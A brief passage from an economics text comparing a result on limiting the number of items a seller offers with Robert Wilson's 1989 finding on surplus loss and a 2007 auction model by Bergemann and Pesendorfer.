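They compare their result with one by Robert Wilson from 1989. When the aim is to maximise total surplus, a limit of N items reduces it only by an amount of order 1/N², but each extra item still helps. For a profit-maximising seller, the reduction in buyers' surplus outweighs these small losses in total surplus. Similarly, in a 2007 auction model by Bergemann and Martin Pesendorfer, the number of items in the optimal mechanism stops growing once the permitted number is large enough.
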